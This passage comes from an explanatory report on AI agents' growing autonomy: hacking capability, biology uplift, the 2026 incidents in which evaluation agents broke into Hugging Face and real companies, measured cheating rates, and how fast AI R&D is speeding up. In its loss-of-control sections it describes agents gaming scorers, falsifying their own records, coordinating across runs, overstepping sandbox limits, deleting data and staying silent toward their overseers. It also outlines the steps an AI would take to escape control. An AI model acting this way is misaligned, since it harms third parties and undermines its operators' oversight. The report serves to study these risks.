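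Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating of both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating, particularly on the second criterion. Much of the apparent conflict may come from the word "hardened", which covers anything from a network that follows good practice to one that specialists have spent years securing.

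### More flaws found, but few more exploited

If agents are this good at finding flaws, public records should show it. METR's August note compares the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 with 2025. The last column adjusts for how much of the year the data covers.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
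| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Finders credited AI for 42% of the new cURL flaws, but only 11% of Firefox's and about 1% of Microsoft's. Some people may use AI without mentioning it. METR suggests that others may be spending more on finding flaws, including by traditional methods, because they fear what AI will find. The AI-credited flaws in cURL were less serious on average, with 12 of 15 rated low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across the sources that rate severity, serious flaws increased too, though generally by less.

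Attackers' known use of software flaws has grown far more slowly than the number of flaws disclosed. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the 10% figure may still rise. The records also leave out any flaw that an attacker found and kept secret. Although they are good evidence that people are finding more flaws, it is hard to judge from them whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

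### Criminals and states

In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. The attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the operation, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many attacks, as long as the remaining work doesn't become harder. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a US government contractor and uses these cases to argue for faster investment in AI for both attack and defence, so its warnings should be read with some caution.

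By September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using agent software that security professionals had built to test their own defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

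These attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical criminal. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, as the argument from autonomy predicts for easy targets. An organisation that left an old flaw unrepaired might once have escaped attack because no criminal had time to look for it, but agents can search with little human effort. The NCSC did not publish a count, so it is unclear how much attacks increased.

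Criminals still use far less advanced methods than the Astra models used in Zero Energy, partly because they lack access to the versions AISI tested. Those versions had their safeguards switched off, while the public version has safeguards against helping with higher-risk hacking. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The attackers the NCSC describes relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access.

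Open models are improving too. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't later withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese open model had caught up with a restricted American model released in June. On one simulated company network, Kimi completed 3 of 10 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 2, a difference too small to show that either is better. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could break into Zero Energy.

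AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as capable at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between about March and June 2027. Restricting access to the strongest models therefore gives defenders some extra months, but it doesn't protect anyone who leaves known flaws unrepaired during that time.

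### Defenders use the same agents

Defenders can often search a program for flaws more easily than attackers can, because they have the code and permission to test it. When AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, every model found problems worth fixing. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software that automated tools had already tested for millions of hours of computing time. Once maintainers fix a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer use it against those users.

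Dave Chismon of the NCSC nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's computer. A hospital that lets an agent install software fixes unsupervised might lose its patient records, so somebody has to test each change and choose a safe time for it. Defenders therefore have less freedom than attackers to avoid the messy work that agents do worst.

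Good software makers may well come out ahead, since they can find flaws before release and send repairs automatically. Organisations with old systems and few technical staff are likely to do worse. Even for them, agents have not removed the need to stay unnoticed long enough to do damage. Monitoring a network and cutting off intruders quickly attacks that link directly, which is why tests without defenders probably overstate the danger to organisations that do this well. (Models have also broken into real systems during tests when nobody had ordered it, as in AISI's *Incident Report*, but that is a failure of control rather than misuse.)

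### Biology: advice and laboratory work

A person attempting dangerous laboratory work could use AI in two ways. They could ask for advice, such as why an experiment failed. Each question is a short task, so a chatbot may be enough and the time horizon matters little. They could also give an agent a long piece of computer work, such as planning a research project or analysing its data. Agents with longer time horizons are more useful for this, but somebody still has to carry out the plan in the laboratory.

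The best evidence on AI advice is a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Knowing what to do apparently did not make up for their lack of practice.

A trial of this size can miss a large effect, especially if few people succeed. For example, if half the novices had AI and it doubled their success rate from 10% to 20%, the difference would probably not be statistically significant. These rates are hypothetical, but they illustrate why the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI gave no help.

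According to the news site DIGIT, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found, more worryingly, that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Both findings could be right if AI helps some novices with some tasks but doesn't enable many more of them to complete a whole set of tasks. The trial is stronger evidence about the average effect of mid-2025 models, because it compared novices with and without AI help.

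The trial's results may not hold for newer models, which may give better advice, and users may have become better at asking for it. METR's results don't resolve this, because a longer time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean better guidance for someone doing lab work. The trial also studied novices, so it provides no evidence about trained biologists who have the practical skills and lack only a piece of specialist knowledge.

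### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for non-novel weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

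Anthropic could still be right about Opus 5.5 despite the trial's result, because the model is more than a year newer than those in the trial. A company can also reasonably take precautions before anyone has proved that a model provides substantial help, since the decisive experiment would mean helping somebody make a weapon.

Autonomy probably matters more for the higher threshold. Experts have already worked out how to make a known weapon, so an AI could help mainly by explaining. A novel weapon would require original research, which involves a long series of choices about what to try next. The test with pairs of research proposals showed that agents are still weak at this kind of judgement, but they are improving.

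Even an agent with excellent judgement would need experimental results, and a person has to do the experiments by hand. Each experiment takes time, and a mistake may injure that person or attract attention, so a low success rate offers more protection against biological misuse than against hacking. Laboratory robots could weaken that protection by letting an agent run experiments directly, although their owners could still refuse the work.

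The need for trials and factories also slows defenders. A software maker can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but no equivalent exists for a disease. This slower response makes controls on biological materials and laboratories more valuable.

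## How does autonomy bear on losing control of AI?

An agent can act against its operators' wishes in three ways. It can overstep its limits while doing the job they gave it, like the agent that destroyed weeks of computation to free up disk space. It can escape, which means keeping itself running on computers its operators don't control. Or it can sabotage its operators, deliberately working against them for some aim of its own.

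An agent can overstep in a short task, because one careless command is enough. A longer task gives it more chances to issue such a command and more time to build on the result.

Escaping human control would be a long project for an AI agent. The agent would have to copy its own weights, find computers powerful enough to run them, pay for or steal the computing time, and keep the copy running while people tried to shut it down. Much of this work is messy because conditions change, other people are involved, and one mistake can end the attempt.

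An agent can commit sabotage quickly, for example by planting one flaw in a program, but hiding it may take a long time. If operators keep reviewing the agent's work, the agent has to avoid suspicion for weeks, across many separate runs. Sabotage would matter most where agents help build the next generation of AI.

Most of the evidence is about overstepping, and the most serious known cases became public in 2026.

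### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a flag, working alone and without internet access. According to ExploitGym's developers, 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

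On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help on an internal service that all the agents could reach, and others answered. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and had broken into its servers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their runs.

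The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag, so they went looking for information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the flags. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

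Many agents recognised that the attack was not allowed. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that other agents were carrying out the attack, and concluded "We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six in the whole collection considered it.

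Survival doesn't seem to have been the motive either. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. Many had already decided their own tasks were lost, so they had little to give up. Still, agents that put survival first would not have volunteered.

Long unsupervised runs contributed directly to the incident. Many of the agents ran for days, and OpenAI found that those behind it had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. As agents reasoned for longer, some turned to riskier strategies. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. An agent with a small budget would have failed and stopped, but these agents had days to look for another way.

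Whether this was a loss of control depends on what "cannot reliably stop" means. OpenAI could stop the runs, but it took a long time to realise that it needed to. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages, but agents were using it to communicate again within days. By 19 July, when another alert led staff to start stopping the runs, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the company was not using it on these tests.

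### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and the company found a fourth incident in August. In all four, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

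| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database |

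Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic decided it had trusted this reasoning too much. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

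The best evidence for this comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the run and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The long history may therefore have worsened the model's judgement, though Anthropic did not test the effect of length separately.

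Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. It then searched 481 million records, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This suggests such behaviour is rare, although an earlier, much smaller search had missed the fourth incident.

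A separate case, from AISI's testing, is harder to blame on a set-up mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also misbehaved in these tests, and that the agents' targets included real people and organisations. The agents also showed signs of deception, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic's finding that its models hid nothing therefore applies only to its own four incidents.

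### Has any agent escaped?

None of these agents is known to have copied itself to outside computers and kept running there. The most detailed public tests of whether an agent could do so date from April 2025, when AISI's RepliBench divided the task into parts, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights and keeping a copy running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do many of the parts at least some of the time. But models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, and AISI concluded that they were not yet a credible threat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so these results are weak evidence about models with horizons of a day or more.

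The 2026 incidents provide some newer evidence on individual parts of an escape. OpenAI's agents ran programs on a computer that another company's customer had rented, and they took over a cluster inside OpenAI. An agent with that much access may have much of what it needs to escape. Mythos 5, at least, still had trouble with money and identity. It needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free email service that didn't require a number.

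OpenAI's agents also kept their project going without any one agent having to keep running. The agent that started the main message board was running low on budget when a new agent with the same task arrived, so it handed over its notes. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Stopping one agent would have made little difference, because the messages and shared tools would have remained. Continuing a project this way is much easier than escaping, since the agents relied on OpenAI to keep paying for the computers and starting new runs.

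### Is there evidence of sabotage?

No public account of these incidents identifies an agent that set out to undermine its operators for reasons of its own, but agents did deceive. OpenAI's agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained successful small-scale tests of such falsification. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak.

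An agent that learns to falsify records to raise its score has a skill that would also be useful for sabotage. Operators rely on the same records to find out what happened, so falsifying them can mislead operators even if the agent did it only for the score.

Written reasoning is limited evidence of a model's motives. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that when asked afterwards they describe it as wrong less than half the time. The evidence supports overstepping as the explanation for the 2026 incidents, but it is weak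 grounds for ruling out sabotage by a model that was good at hiding it.

### How often do agents break the rules?

On hard tasks, agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively, according to METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite. AISI has checked for cheating in its hacking tests, defining cheating as using out-of-scope or rule-breaking actions to reach a goal. Every model it checked cheated at least some of the time. Among them, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, with 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and AISI treats them as minimums because its monitor can miss cases. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

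GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of them reliable. In AISI's tests, however, the same model cheated about as often as the two OpenAI models before it, so a cheating rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model.

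The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December. It measures how often 20 models cheat as agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

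The eightfold range in cheating among one company's models is good evidence that capability doesn't make cheating unavoidable. It doesn't show what caused the range, because the models differ in many ways.

There is much less evidence about ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, none of them verified. A language model rated 79% of them as causing minor or negligible damage and 121 (3.4%) as severe. The reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because people are more likely to post about failures than successes and nobody knows how many tasks went well.

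### Why a steady rate matters more on long tasks

The more actions an agent takes in a task, the more likely it is to break a rule at least once, even if its rate of violations per action stays the same. If an agent breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 actions, regardless of what it is doing, the chance of at least one violation is 2% for a task of 20 actions, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000.

Splitting the long task into 100 short ones would not reduce the number of violations, but somebody might catch the first violation at a hand-over between tasks, before the agent built on it. At Hugging Face, agents found working login details on 10 July and were running their own programs on the company's servers the next day.

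AISI points out that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if its rate stays the same, because better models may find shortcuts that are more damaging and harder to detect.

Real violations, however, cluster on tasks where the agent is stuck, as the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks illustrate, rather than occurring at a steady rate. These figures may therefore overstate the danger of a long task that goes smoothly and greatly understate that of a short, impossible one.

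Cheating spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without seeing anyone else do so. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low rate of cheating among agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a large team will behave.

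### Why test rates don't carry over directly

A test of cheating has to give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and many ordinary tasks don't. Suppose an agent cheats in 8% of runs when there is a tempting shortcut, but only one ordinary task in 100 has one. It would then cheat on 0.08% of ordinary tasks. A company that gave its agents a million ordinary tasks a month would still have 800 cases of cheating a month.

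Safeguards also matter. In an OpenAI test of how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems while working on ExploitGym, using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The agents in July had run without these protections.

Tests can also underestimate how often an agent acts harmfully, because it may behave better if it suspects a test. They can overestimate it if the agent behaves worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Anthropic ran into the second problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody can tell from this result how often they would do it on the real internet.

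### A warning, or a faulty test?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos regards the break-in at Hugging Face as mainly a failure of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that the same lessons apply to Anthropic's incidents and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and had its monitoring switched off. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Both companies can correct these mistakes and have begun to.

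Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, draws a more alarming conclusion. Her personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much a better set-up would fix. Isolation works well for a test because it removes the opportunity to do harm, but it is much less useful for agents at work, many of which need internet access, passwords and permission to change things. AISI's case is important here because the internet access was intentional. McKerchar was also writing the day after Anthropic's first account, which put more of the blame on the set-up than the company does now. A faulty set-up explains how the agents reached real systems,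 but not why so many continued after recognising that they shouldn't.

Better training might address that. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training had then reinforced it. The company is now rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. Anthropic's newer models also did better than Mythos 5, which it thinks is probably due to changes in training. But it could not find a single root cause, and it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. AISI notes that developers reported cheating in leading models more than a year ago and that it may not be easy to train away.

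Training also has to make violations rarer as tasks get longer. At METR's latest pace, time horizons grow about tenfold a year. If the number of actions in a typical task grew as fast, violations per action would have to become ten times rarer every year just to stop the chance of a violation in each task from rising.

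## Can agents speed up AI research itself?

Developers treat automated AI research as a dangerous capability mainly because faster research would leave them less time to fix these problems, although a better training method harms nobody by itself. Suppose agents that can break into well-defended hospitals are four years away at the current pace, and hospitals need three years to replace their oldest systems. If progress becomes twice as fast, the agents will arrive in two years, a year before the hospitals have replaced those systems.

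Agents that do AI research help build their own successors. A mistake or deliberate flaw in their work could end up in a model that millions of people use, and people can check less of the work as it speeds up.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of AI progress into months. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a July 2025 workshop, shows that experts disagree about how likely this is. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, still concluded that the possibility justified preparing at once. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

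### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links:

- Better models do more research labour, or do it better.
- More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
- More research effort produces better models, and the loop starts again.

AI agents can speed up AI research, but progress keeps accelerating only if they speed it up faster than it gets harder. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If each generation takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 10.4 months (12 × 1.3/1.5) and the one after that takes 9. If each takes 1.7 times as much, the next two take 13.6 and 15.4 months, even with the same speedup from AI.

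### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI agents have begun to speed up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

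METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
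|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI help causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's progress without that help would be about 1.2 times its old rate, and AI help multiplies that rate by about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) is not the cause. It is much less certain about the 80% figure, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

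This happened while AI working entirely on its own still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life". In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

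### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers speed up their work. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so the public has to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

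Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR's full case is stronger than its public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking less likely. But METR depends on companies for access, and one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

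The index is also a weakness because its points have no fixed meaning, unlike an hour of human work, which at least in principle means the same anywhere on METR's time-horizon graph. If points are easier to gain near the top of the index, progress will seem to speed up even when it hasn't. Models also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. METR's public evidence isn't enough to determine which is right.

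A change in training methods could also have caused some of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as other models'. This explains the 2024 speed-up well, but it explains the change METR reports less well, because METR's comparison period already includes a year of reasoning models.

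### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says it wants the public and governments to be able to see how fast development is moving.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

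The jump since February probably exaggerates how quickly Claude's contribution grew. Work counts only if Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it, so if much of the work was just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could push a quarter of it over. The ratings may also be too high, because models overrated their own output in Epoch AI's tests.

The work Claude leads also cannot explain METR's estimate by itself. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of a doubling would have to come from work that people and Claude do together, or from Claude finding better ways to do the research.

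Anthropic's other self-assessments have had similar problems. METR thought that a staff survey in the February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at answering such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a claim of fourfold productivity. It calls the claim very unlikely to be true if it meant that Claude was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each actual hour, in meetings as well as in coding.

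Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low figure. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing for that sale as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. Investors might therefore welcome a high figure, but it could also lead governments to impose restrictions.

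### Can models choose good experiments?

Computing power for experiments is expensive, so researchers need to choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this, separately from how well they code. In each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing the text to train a small model on, the model being tested decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming every time. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

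They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. The best human attempt on each task set the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

where both times are those needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

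Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months since then.

The quality of the final results, measured by how far they beat a simple starting solution, improved much more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore become much faster at matching a good expert, but have been slower to improve on the expert's best result. That slower trend may matter more for AI research as a whole once models have produced the results that people could have reached anyway.

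Jaffe and Sherburn also made four tasks messier by not telling the model how they would score its work. This roughly halved the multipliers of the two models they tested. Neither drop was statistically significant with only four tasks, and no expert tried the messier versions. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out how much of a result was due to chance, whereas the strongest human researchers did this first.

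An AI reviewer checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so the result shows that the test rewards skilful use of known ideas, not that models are less inventive than people. The researchers also gave every model its problem, so the test didn't measure how well models choose what to work on. In Anthropic's test, models still did much worse than people at choosing between research proposals.

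### Will computing power hold research back?

If experiments are the bottleneck, more research labour won't help much. Suppose labour and computing power count equally in a formula like the one Kwa used for code:

research progress = (labour)^0.5 × (computing power)^0.5

With computing power unchanged, AI would have to multiply labour by about 2.9 to make progress 1.7 times as fast, and doubling that pace would require four times as much labour. Under the stricter assumption that each experiment needs fixed amounts of labour and computing power, extra labour would not speed up progress at all.

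Davidson argues that METR's finding rules out the strictest view, because Anthropic sped up even though its computing power was growing no faster than before. But a bottleneck could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some better methods may work only in very large models, and researchers can't discover those without more computing power. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

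Better choice of experiments would ease a shortage of computing power, since a multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate its possible effect by adding it to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI can keep speeding up algorithmic progress on its own only if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual rise at about 9%, without counting better choice of experiments. In *TasteVal*, that skill alone made computing power go about 16% further with each point.

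With this added, the loop in a fully automated laboratory sustains itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself across only about half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, because they depend on results from small tasks on one chip carrying over to the largest training projects.

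Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation is coming sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which would be more than society could handle.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

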